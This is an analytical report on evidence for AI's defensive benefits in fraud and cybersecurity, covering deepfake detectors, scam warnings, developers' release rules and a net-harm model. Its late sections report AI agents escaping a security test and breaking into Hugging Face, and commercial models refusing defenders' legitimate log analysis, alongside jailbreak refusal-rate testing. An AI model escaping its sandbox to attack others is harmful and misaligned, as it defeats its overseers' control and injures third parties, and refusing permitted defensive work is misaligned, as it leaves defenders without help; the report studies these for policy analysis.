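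The researchers also showed muted clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the fakes and called 24% of the genuine clips fake. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would have caught only 24% of the fakes, so the paper is too pessimistic in describing their performance as near chance.

| Source of fake clips | Fakes that people caught (chance: 24%) | Best detector's AUC (chance: 50%) |
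|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% | 66.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% | 88.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% | 76.6% |
| Wan 2.2, starting from a real frame | 33.6% | 87.7% |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real frame | 25.2% | 83.8% |

The last column overstates the detectors' performance, because it shows the best of nine for each generator, picked after the results were known. It still suggests where a detector could provide uplift. People could barely distinguish the LTX clips from real ones, while several detectors picked up traces that people can't see. A detector would have added less to what people noticed unaided in the Grok Imagine clips.

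How well people detect synthetic media varies with the material and with who is judging it. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of fake faces and found that untrained people often did little better than guessing on high-quality ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. But in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people outperformed automated video detectors, and those with the most experience of AI made the fewest errors.

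### Compression, scoring and government tests

Victims rarely see the original file of a fake. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) points out that many image tests use clean output straight from the generator, so they may not reflect performance after compression, screenshots or a photograph of a screen. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), which presents its own detection system, cites a benchmark in which simple reductions in quality defeated most open-source detectors. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, poor quality affected people more than detectors. The detectors' average AUC was 1.9 points higher on high-resolution video than on low-resolution video, while people's was more than 8 points higher.

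Scammers can also exploit a detector's weaknesses. Chandra and colleagues found that the share of fake audio that retrained detectors missed rose by about 26% when the audio had background music, which takes no technical skill to add.

A buyer can easily misread a vendor's accuracy figure. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested a commercial tool from Incode that was 91% accurate but had an AUC of only 52.7%. A tool can get such scores by giving nearly every item the more common label. The comparison may also be unfair to Incode, which designed the tool to check customers' identities.

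*VendorBench-100* (2026) compared 36 systems on the same 100 difficult images. Commercial services generally came first, general-purpose AI models that can read images second, and most open-source detectors last. With only 100 images, a tool that is right 80% of the time could easily score from 72% to 88%, so small differences in rank mean little. *AIGI-26* (2026) contains many more images, from 26 generators, 12 of them released in 2026.

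Governments have begun to run their own tests. The *GenAI* programme at NIST, the US standards agency, has a 2026 deepfake task that uses faces of people who don't exist. NIST alters the images to fool detectors while keeping them realistic to people, and checks face swaps against face-verification software. This is closer to the fraud a bank encounters than a test on unaltered images would be, but NIST's description contains no scores.

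The UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* describes a framework for testing detectors on impersonation, fraud and sexual images. More than 350 experts took part in a government-funded detection challenge that Microsoft hosted. In its February 2026 announcement, the government promised that the results would set standards for industry but gave no scores.

### Testing the writer and the detector together

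A paired test would have AI models both write deceptive messages and try to catch them. NIST (2025) ran a similar test in a pilot study of ordinary text. Some teams submitted systems that summarised articles, and others submitted systems that tried to tell those summaries from human ones. Six generator teams made 48 valid submissions and eleven detector teams made 348, according to NIST's workshop overview. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Discriminators*, by Awad, Iyer and colleagues, extends the approach to images and calls detectors "defenders".

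These tests measure whether a detector recognises AI output, not whether it recognises a scam. A detector that scores well could still flag an honest email that a bank wrote with AI and miss a scam that a criminal wrote by hand. A paired test of scam messages would need to count how many messages get past the filter and how many readers comply.

As an invented example, suppose criminals send 1,000 scam messages written by people, an ordinary filter lets 10% through, and 2% of the people who see one pay, which makes two victims. If an AI model writes the messages instead, 20% get through and 5% of the people who see one pay, which makes ten victims. If the same model also runs the filter and lets only 4% through, there are two victims again. The model's help to attackers and defenders cancels out in this example, except that defenders also have to count the honest messages the filter blocks.

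Some defensive tools generate scam text to warn people. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025) describes a system that predicts what a scammer would say next and shows the prediction to the user. Its test used four scam conversations and four innocent ones, and the predicted replies sounded like a scam in both. The innocent conversations are essential to the test because such a tool could make people distrust an honest caller.

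*SCRIPTMIND* (2026) comes closer to measuring uplift by comparing three groups who heard the same simulated phone scam. One group had no alerts, one had a single alert when the caller asked for financial information, and one saw continuous AI predictions of the caller's next words. However, the participants were observing someone else's call and had no money at stake.

### Do people heed warnings?

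Scam victims can be hard to warn. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 people who had lost money to online scams in China. Nine had seen a warning while paying, and two of those nine asked the scammer about it.

Wen and colleagues then tested two new warnings on Alipay, a payment service with more than 100 million transactions a day. Both stated directly that the user might be the target of a scam and described typical tricks. Alipay's risk software selected which payments to interrupt, and the service randomly assigned users to see the existing warning or one of the new ones.

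| Warning | Users | Fraud cases per 1,000 warnings | Harmless payments completed per 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | over 4 million | 2.4 | 946 |
| New warning 1 | 43,015 | 1.3 | 904 |
| New warning 2 | 153,470 | 1.7 | 909 |

The paper gives the fraud rates as 0.24, 0.13 and 0.17 without a unit. They must be percentages, since harmless payments followed over 90% of the warnings. By these rates, the new warnings cut fraud by 46% and 29%, not by the 62.3% and 45.8% that the paper claims.

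For each fraud case it prevented, warning 1 also stopped about 38 harmless payments (42 ÷ 1.1). A bank may accept that if the interrupted customers pay later. At least 94.6% of the existing warnings were false alarms, which is expected when fraud is rare.

The Alipay trial is good evidence that the wording of fraud warnings matters, because it measured reported fraud among real users. It isn't evidence about generative AI, since people wrote the warnings. Everyone in the trial saw some warning, so the figures don't show how much a warning helps compared with none. Two of the eight researchers worked for Ant Group, Alipay's operator.

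Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered a randomised trial of a larger set of interventions, planned for August 2023 with about 150,000 users of a Chinese payment platform. The trial would compare general and personalised reminders, a voice warning from an AI agent, a 15-minute delay, and a block that users could lift by verifying their details. The planned outcomes included fraud complaints and the amounts lost, but the registry lists no results.

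Even that trial might have been too small. If fraud was as rare as in Alipay's test, detecting a fall from 0.24% to 0.17% would take about 65,000 people per group, and the plan was for about 30,000.

*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) found in a field study that people responded to spoken warnings about scam phone calls. For ethical reasons, the researchers stopped at the point where a caller asks the victim to "press one", so they couldn't tell whether the warnings would have protected anyone's bank details. They did not test AI-generated warnings.

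### What companies claim

Google has some of the most widely available AI scam warnings, but its published figures mostly measure activity. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* claims that Google protects users from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes every item Google blocked or flagged as possible spam, and Google gives no false-alarm rate for it. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, the feature that listens for scams during calls is off by default and "not 100% accurate". People who turn it on may already be more careful than those who don't.

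Google also tested a warning in the UK with the banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes the warning, which appears when someone opens a banking app while sharing their screen with an unknown caller and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. This rule needs no AI. 9to5Google quotes Google's claim that the warning helped "thousands of users end calls" that could have cost them money. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of those calls were scams, or how many users would have hung up anyway.

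One payment platform uses an AI agent to interview users about scams. *CASE* (2025) reports that the information from these interviews led to 21% more enforcement actions. The increase could mean that the platform stopped more criminals, penalised more innocent users, or both.

### What official loss figures can show

National statistics show roughly how much money people report losing, by type of scam and payment method. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $2.7 billion in online fraud losses in 2018, as Wen and colleagues note. In the UK, the Payment Systems Regulator counted over 120,000 people whom scammers persuaded to send a bank transfer in 2023, with losses of about £0.5 billion in total. The two figures aren't comparable, because the American one depends on victims filing a complaint and the British one covers a single payment method.

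Neither figure can show by itself whether AI defences work, partly because the share of victims who report can change. If true losses fall by 10% while reporting rises from 20% to 25% of losses, the official figure rises by 12.5% (0.9 × 25 ÷ 20). This is a concern in the UK, where victims of transfer scams have had more reason to report since October 2024, because banks must now reimburse most of them. Surveys of random households can correct for this because they also ask about unreported fraud.

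Criminals also switch methods. If banks make transfers harder, a scammer can ask for cryptocurrency or gift cards, and transfer losses will fall even if total losses don't. Large banks and phone makers adopt new tools at about the same time as criminals do, so no unaffected group remains within a country to use as a comparison.

### A staggered rollout

Companies could create a comparison group by introducing a tool to customers in stages, in random order. Suppose a bank divides its customers into three groups and starts showing each group an AI warning in a different quarter. The table shows invented losses in thousands of pounds.

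| Group | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (warning from second quarter) | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| B (warning from third quarter) | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| C (warning from fourth quarter) | 200 | 240 | 320 |

Group A's losses rose by 20% between the first and third quarters, but losses in group C, which had no warning yet, rose by 60%. If A had followed the same trend, it would have lost 160 instead of 120, so the warning cut its losses by 25%, an effect that A's figures alone would hide. The warning also cut group B's losses by 25%. They stayed at 60 when the warning arrived, but would have reached 80 if they had risen by a third, as C's did. Because the warning started at different times in the two groups, coincidence is less likely to explain the result.

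The design can still mislead if criminals move from one group to another. Suppose the warning stops them taking 30 from group A in the second quarter, and they take it from group C instead. C's losses are then 270, up 35% from the first quarter, so A appears to have avoided a third of its expected losses, even though criminals have stolen as much in total as they would have without the warning. The bank should publish total losses too, including those through other payment methods where it can trace them.

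The evaluation should also compare all customers offered the warning, whether or not they turn it on, with all those still waiting for it. Otherwise the tool would look better than it is, because careful customers are more likely to opt in. The number of cases matters as well as the amount lost, because one very large theft can distort a quarter's total.

Such a study is practical. Google already releases its warnings by country and device, and Google (2025) said it would assess the UK pilot before a wider release. Researchers have also run large randomised trials of fraud prevention. *Building Critical Capabilities to Combat Digital Financial Fraud* (Bird and Mazer, 2026) tested whether 27,162 mobile-money users in Uganda could learn to spot scams from a phone game.

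The clearest evidence of prevented fraud so far is for Alipay's reworded warnings, but they worked because of better wording, not generative AI. The deepfake detectors have been evaluated only on detection scores, and Google's warnings mainly on counts of alerts and interrupted calls. A bank choosing between them would learn more from one well-run staggered rollout than from another benchmark.

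## How do AI developers use defensive benefits to justify release and access decisions?

AI companies often justify releasing a model by pointing to the help it will give defenders, or justify restricting it by arguing that defenders need time to prepare. The written rules for these decisions, such as OpenAI's, mostly concern harm and give little formal weight to helping defenders.

### What the rules count

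Before OpenAI releases a model that has reached its High or Critical level, the company's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether they do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI tells the group to consider the model's capability level, the harms it could lead to, how well the safeguards work, and the risk that other companies' models already pose, but does not list help to defenders.

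Elsewhere, the framework's guidelines call on OpenAI to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence if a model is High for cyber, but they don't specify how much it should contribute or how to measure the result. OpenAI may also argue that a release is safe because only trustworthy people will have access. On that argument, a programme for vetted defenders counts as reducing risk, whether or not its members achieve anything with the model.

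The main text of OpenAI's framework has no clause that lets benefits offset risk. It does allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, find that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. This provision accounts for what attackers could already get elsewhere, as Reflection did when it assessed Beam. The framework has no equivalent provision for what defenders could already do without the new model.

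OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, takes the same approach. OpenAI considers the "scale and probability of harm" and the strength of its safeguards when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It also says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber attacks. If it published those estimates, outsiders could compare them with estimates of the harm that defenders prevent.

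One good reason to leave benefits out of release and access decisions is that a company that could offset risk with benefits would be judging its own product, and it can nearly always think of a benefit. Under a fixed limit on risk, an optimistic forecast about patches can't justify releasing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people. But a fixed limit also treats a model that would prevent a great deal of harm the same as one that would prevent none, and it can't help a company choose between two access plans that both stay within the limit.

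Other companies' rules also leave a lot to judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they scored in 2025 used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, and often left unclear who had the final say. Anthropic's framework scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover written commitments and may not reflect what companies do. Still, a company with rules this loose could give defensive benefits as much or as little weight as it liked without breaking them.

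### Giving defenders access first

Benefits can also help a company decide who should have access. Differential access means deliberately giving defenders an AI capability earlier or more fully than other people. Its proponents describe a scale from promoting a model widely, through managed access for vetted users, to limiting it to a few selected defenders. They say developers should restrict access more for more capable models. They also argue that developers usually ask how people could misuse a capability, without checking whether important defenders could use it safely.

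To correct this, proponents pair each offensive capability with a defensive one and suggest which defenders should have it first.

| Help to attackers | Help to defenders | Defenders who might come first |
|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Monitoring threats and one's own systems | Government security agencies |
| Writing malware and attack tools | Writing and automating security tools | Cloud providers, makers of security tools |
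| Using tools to carry out attacks | Running security tools and controls | Managed security providers, critical infrastructure |
| Staying hidden | Detecting intruders and responding to them | Incident-response firms |
| Getting in through flaws or deception | Writing secure software and fixing weaknesses | Software developers, security researchers |

Paired attack and defensive tasks differ in how much skill they share. Finding a flaw is much the same work for both sides, while hiding from a security team and spotting an intruder take different skills. A developer could therefore probably release a model that is good at detecting intruders with less risk than one that is good at finding flaws, but only if it had tested the model on both the attack and defensive tasks.

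The proposed rule for setting access makes little use of that information. It relies on the model's highest score in any area, on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). Taken literally, the rule would place the same restrictions on a model that scored 5 at detecting intruders and 2 at everything else as on one that scored 5 at breaking in. The rule is simple and cautious, but it could keep a useful detector from defenders when attackers would gain little from it.

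Restriction also has drawbacks, which its proponents acknowledge. Attackers may get similar capabilities from open-weight models, theft or their own research while most defenders still have nothing comparable. Vetting tends to favour large organisations, although schools, hospitals and water companies are frequent targets with little money for security. Proponents respond that priority should go to defenders whose work protects others, such as the makers of widely used software.

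### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to the partners in Project Glasswing and withheld it from the public. Anthropic argued that a model this good at finding and exploiting flaws should help defenders fix them before attackers had anything similar.

Anthropic's main evidence of benefit has been its count of confirmed flaws, most of which it published after the decision. Outsiders couldn't run the model to test its abilities, and they couldn't check most of the findings while Anthropic withheld details of unpatched flaws.

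Mosk's comparison of companies with and without early access is the closest thing to an independent test, but it found no measurable change in how many flaws attackers exploited. Even a clear fall in attacks would have shown only that giving partners the model was better than giving it to nobody. Anthropic also had to choose between a restricted release and a wide one, and the comparison can't test that choice because nobody can observe the attacks a wide release would have led to.

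Measuring the benefit of a restricted release, however precisely, doesn't settle whether the restriction was right, because that also depends on what a wide release would have done. Suppose, as an invented example, that a restricted release prevents 100 breaches. A wide release would prevent 250, because smaller organisations could use the model too, but attackers would use it to cause 400. That is 150 more breaches overall, so the restricted release is better by 250. Now suppose attackers would have caused 350 of those 400 anyway with other models. The wide release then adds only 50 breaches and prevents 250, which is 200 fewer overall, so it is better than the restricted release by 100.

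### OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely but trained it to refuse advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI released the model 27 days later.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the company's first Critical rating and claimed that the safeguards were good enough for release. A small group of testers would first get access to Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI would then extend this access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

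The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level, and the company had expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It was still working on that update in August. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. OpenAI also paused some of Astra's training for two weeks. The September post describes the new safeguards in some detail, but not how well they had to perform to pass.

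Almost all the post's evidence of Astra's cybersecurity abilities is about attack. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because these might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working on them, Astra found and used two zero-days. With experts directing the tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

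OpenAI ran the V8 test with the access that Daybreak Blue members would have, so the results indicate what a vetted defender could use, but not whether defenders would fix more flaws or catch more intruders.

The evidence on safeguards is more relevant to the decision. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, there would be a 59% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915¹⁰). The real risk should be lower, because OpenAI also runs programs that look for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Outsiders can't verify the 91.5% refusal rate without the company's set of jailbreaks.

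Defenders also need to know the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests that Astra refuses, which the post doesn't give. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of every 10,000 security requests come from attackers and that Astra refuses 5% of the rest. At its 91.5% refusal rate for malicious requests, it would refuse about 92 of those and 495 legitimate ones, or more than five legitimate requests for each malicious one.

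OpenAI had earlier said that its safeguards should "meaningfully help defenders while limiting misuse". In the September post, it concedes that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task run through the API, which other software uses to connect to the model, stops. That would be most disruptive for a company that runs the model unattended in its own defences. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing their vulnerabilities.

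OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a launch-day summary, claims that Astra is better than Sol at handling unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. It gives no refusal rate for defenders and doesn't discuss how Astra would help them.

OpenAI offered better evidence of defensive benefits in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised work such as writing exploits. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 new Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla had begun releasing fixes. This figure is more reliable than OpenAI's Linux totals because Mozilla judged the severity. However, it covers only work by OpenAI's own staff and doesn't show what customers did with the model.

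### When safeguards block defenders

In July 2026 an attacker broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safeguards on commercial models hindered its investigation. After the company's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, staff sent a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker to leading commercial models to find out what had happened. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and exploit code.

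The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face says this let them do in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company.

Hugging Face doesn't say how many requests the safeguards blocked, how much time the team lost, or which models refused. Fortune (2026) describes one unnamed model from a leading US company, while *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Claude Opus and Fable. The harm from the refusals was the difference between what the team achieved with GLM-5.2 and what it would have achieved with the blocked models. That difference may have been small for a company that specialises in running AI models, but a hospital with no suitable hardware might have had to read the logs by hand.

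Hugging Face complained that the attacker was "bound by no usage policy". It didn't yet know that the attackers were OpenAI's own agents, which had escaped from a security test for which OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. OpenAI claims, based on its own later testing, that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is a weak argument for removing such safeguards, even though similar ones obstructed the investigation. Hugging Face says it isn't arguing for their removal, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident.

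David Mytton, chief executive of the security company Arcjet, argues in a column for SC Media that defence has to run on models that defenders control. This would solve the problem of models refusing defenders' requests, but attackers can download the same open-weight models and use them without restrictions. Providers could instead approve incident responders and keep the safeguards in place for everyone else. Approval would have to come before an incident, because intruders can spread quickly. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal systems over a single weekend.

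One incident isn't enough to estimate a refusal rate. Codex CLI's refusal rates on BountyBench don't help much, because they combine attacking tasks with defensive ones. Researchers could measure the rate more directly by asking hosted models to analyse logs from past incidents. They should also submit similar material with requests to continue the attack, since a model that refused neither kind of request would be very helpful to defenders but would do nothing to stop attackers.

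### Commercial interests and the cost of withholding

Critics have good reason to be wary of these claims, because the companies that sell access to the models also judge how dangerous they are, decide who counts as a defender and choose which results to publish. Even restricting a model can help advertise it, because customers may conclude that it is unusually powerful. Stenberg suspected that the restrictions on Mythos worked this way.

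Another complaint is that the rules don't require much proof. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls it better organised than its predecessor but says the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. For example, a reader can't tell whether a refusal rate of 80% would also have been good enough for Astra.

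However, commercial interest doesn't always favour release. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up possible sales when they limited access, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development. These decisions make it less likely that their concern about misuse was only for show, but they aren't evidence that defenders benefited.

Developers argue that withholding a model also weakens security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use advanced AI before strong offensive capabilities become widely available. If the window is short, each month without access takes away time defenders could have used to fix flaws. Besides access, OpenAI wants governments and AI companies to deal with older problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance.

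The window's value to defenders depends on how much they can fix before it closes. Astra came out about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, when most of the flaws in Glasswing's early reports were probably still unfixed. If Astra's safeguards had failed, attackers could have used it to look for those flaws. The case for wider access is therefore strongest for organisations that can patch their own software quickly, as Mozilla did. It is weaker for open-source projects that already receive more reports than they can handle, unless the model also helps them check reports and write patches.

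## How would a net assessment be designed and weighed?

Developers' rules leave out defensive benefits partly because there is no agreed way to weigh them against harm. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *Risk Tiers* on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. They conclude that companies should consider a model's benefits alongside its risks, but that researchers must get better at measuring benefits before anyone can compare the two well.

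Some assessments already look at both sides. Potter and colleagues used a similar method to study AI's effects on attacks and on defences, then predicted which would gain more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) combines tests of models' offensive ability with experiments in hardening systems automatically through repeated rounds of attack and defence. A net assessment would also have to convert the results for both sides into expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability.

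### Building the assessment

Assessors should start with one threat and one group of victims, such as ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals encrypt a firm's files and demand payment. A broader category such as "cyber" could hide a rise in attacks on small firms behind a fall in attacks on banks. The choice of victim group also determines which defensive tools matter, because a tool that needs a security team does little for a firm without one.

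Next, the assessors should choose a baseline and use it for both attackers and defenders. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists a company's previous model and a competitor's model as possible baselines. It argues that relative risk is easier to estimate than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them.

Using competitors' models as the baseline can make every company look harmless. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that companies can justify unacceptable risk-taking by counting only their marginal risk, which is the risk one company adds to what already exists. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 99.2% (1 − 0.2³), and it would still be 96% if one of them stopped, so each developer can truthfully claim to add only about three percentage points. Assessors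 can guard against this by also comparing the new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year.

Both sides then work on matched tasks with equal budgets. Attackers might try to encrypt the files of a simulated firm, while defenders try to keep it running. Where the assessors can afford it, people should do the tasks with and without the model. The assessors also have to estimate what share of small firms will use the defensive tool, and by what date. Surveys, sales records and internet scans can help.

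The last step is to convert the results for both sides into the same unit of harm and report a range. Money works for most ransomware, but deaths caused by an attack on a clinic need a separate count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a numerical score can hide uncertainty. It also describes audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could sometimes veto publishing bad results. The remedies it lists include pooled funding and a legal right to publish critical findings.

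### A simple model of net harm

A short formula shows how the estimates fit together. If harm without the new model is 1, harm with it is

*a* × *u* × (1 − *c* × *d*),

where *a* is the growth in the number of attempted attacks, *u* is the growth in the share of attempts that succeed, *c* is the share of targets that deploy the new defence, and *d* is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the defence stops.

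Suppose a model leads to 50% more ransomware attempts (*a* = 1.5) and makes each one 20% more likely to succeed (*u* = 1.2). It also powers a defence that stops 60% of attacks that would otherwise succeed, but only 30% of small firms use it. Harm is then 1.5 × 1.2 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) = 1.476, a rise of about 48%. These numbers and the others used with the formula below are illustrative.

Harm stays level when *c* × *d* equals 1 − 1/(*a* × *u*), so the break-even share of firms is

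*c* = [1 − 1/(*a* × *u*)] / *d*.

In the example, this is about 74%. The table changes one or two of the numbers at a time.

| Case | *a* | *u* | *c* | *d* | Change in harm | Break-even *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 1.5 | 1.2 | 30% | 60% | +48% | 74% |
| Twice as many firms protected | 1.5 | 1.2 | 60% | 60% | +15% | 74% |
| Better defence | 1.5 | 1.2 | 30% | 90% | +31% | 49% |
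| Fewer extra attempts | 1.2 | 1.2 | 30% | 60% | +18% | 51% |
| Much more help to attackers | 2.0 | 1.5 | 30% | 60% | +146% | None |

In the last case, the number of successful attacks triples, so a defence that stops 60% of them can't bring harm back to its old level even if every firm uses it.

Real assessors would have a range for each number. Suppose *a* is between 1.2 and 2, *u* between 1.1 and 1.5, *c* between 10% and 60%, and *d* between 40% and 80%. Harm could then fall by as much as 31% or rise by as much as 188%. Across the 16 combinations of the lowest and highest values, harm clearly rises in 13, barely changes in one and falls in two. Even a range this wide is useful, because it shows that harm will probably rise unless adoption is near the top of its range.

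The formula ignores the cost of false alarms and outages. It also assumes that each successful attack does as much damage as before, although AI could help criminals demand larger ransoms or help firms recover faster. Finally, it assumes that attackers choose targets without regard to who is protected. If the 30% of firms with the defence received only 15% of the attempts, harm in the starting example would rise by 64% instead of 48%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adds that attacks can spread between connected systems, and that attackers constantly adapt, which soon makes models built on past data obsolete.

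Time is missing too. Suppose the attackers' gains arrive at once, while firms adopt the defence over four years.

| Year | Share of firms protected | Harm (1 = without the model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.69 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.48 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.26 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.94 |
| Average | | 1.34 |

By the fourth year the model is reducing harm, but over all four years harm is 34% higher than it would have been without the model. Assessing only the fourth year would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from assessing the whole period.

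The formula is least useful for attacks that have never happened, because it needs a starting number to multiply. Assessors would have to estimate the number of such attacks directly, with little evidence.

### Existing models of cyber risk

The most detailed published attempt at this kind of calculation covers only attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated

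annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The growth in the first two terms together corresponds to *a* in the simple formula, and the growth in the third corresponds to *u*.

They first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to set a baseline in which AI gave attackers negligible help. They then divided each attack into the steps an attacker has to complete, such as getting in and moving between machines. The probability that the attack succeeds is the product of the probabilities for each step, given success in the step before.

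To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular task from Cybench or BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for ransomware attacks on small firms, in two rounds with a discussion in between (a Delphi study). Because expert time is scarce and a single attack can require 50 estimates per person, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the estimates for the other eight attacks as five different characters. They then drew random values from the estimated ranges many times (a Monte Carlo simulation) to get a range for total harm.

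With the best AI of late 2025, expected harm rose above the baseline for seven of the nine attacks, and it rose most for phishing by amateurs. None of the four terms consistently accounted for the increase, which suggests that a test of attackers' success rate alone would miss much of the harm.

Expected harm fell for the other two attacks, ransomware against large firms and espionage by states, but this is weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers. Claude did mention in its explanations that AI tools might hinder them, but it also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

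Claude's estimates may generally be too low. On the one attack that both the experts and Claude assessed, the experts predicted much larger increases in harm, with differences that could exceed a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also dated because they are based on a top Cybench score of 55%, which newer models have far exceeded.

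The researchers held defences fixed because they thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. That is a reason to count the defenders' gains later, but not to leave them out. With defences fixed, the results estimate offensive uplift but can't show whether harm will rise once defenders respond.

Murray and colleagues say their models would be easy to extend to defence, and a natural way to do so is to use the models' division of an attack into steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ransomware attack has three steps.

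| | Getting in | Moving between machines | Encrypting files | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8.0% |
| AI helps the attacker | 24% | 50% | 80% | 9.6% |
| AI helps both sides | 24% | 20% | 80% | 3.8% |

AI makes the attack 1.2 times as likely to succeed, and the defence then stops 60% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. These are the values of *u* and *d* in the starting example. Modelling the steps also shows where a defence would help most. The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends using such models to find attackers' bottlenecks and concentrate defensive resources there.

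A simpler way is to multiply the total by a single factor. Murray and colleagues suggest doing this for safeguards, with a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a model. The total could be multiplied by 1 − *c* × *d* in the same way.

Either method needs evidence about defence. BountyBench could supply some, because it includes patching tasks, although the researchers used its scores for detecting flaws to define the state of the art. Experts would still have to judge how much a model's measured patching ability would reduce successful ransomware attacks. No data links patching scores to successful attacks, or offensive scores to real attacks.

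### How drug regulators weigh benefit against harm

Drug regulators have to compare a new medicine's benefits and harms before it can be sold. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that all drugs can have adverse effects, so showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The agency's reviewers complete a table of the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusions on four subjects, then explain their overall judgement instead of reducing it to a single number. The same subjects would suit an assessment of AI.

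| Subject in a drug review | Equivalent for ransomware against small firms |
|---|---|
| The condition | How much harm ransomware does to these firms now |
| Current treatments | What existing security tools and rival models can already do |
| Benefit | How many attacks the new model stops, and at which firms |
| Risk and its management | How much the model helps attackers, and how well access controls limit this |

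A drug company has to provide "substantial evidence" that its drug works. AI developers don't have to meet a similar standard when they claim that a release will help defenders, and most of the evidence they have offered so far probably wouldn't meet one.

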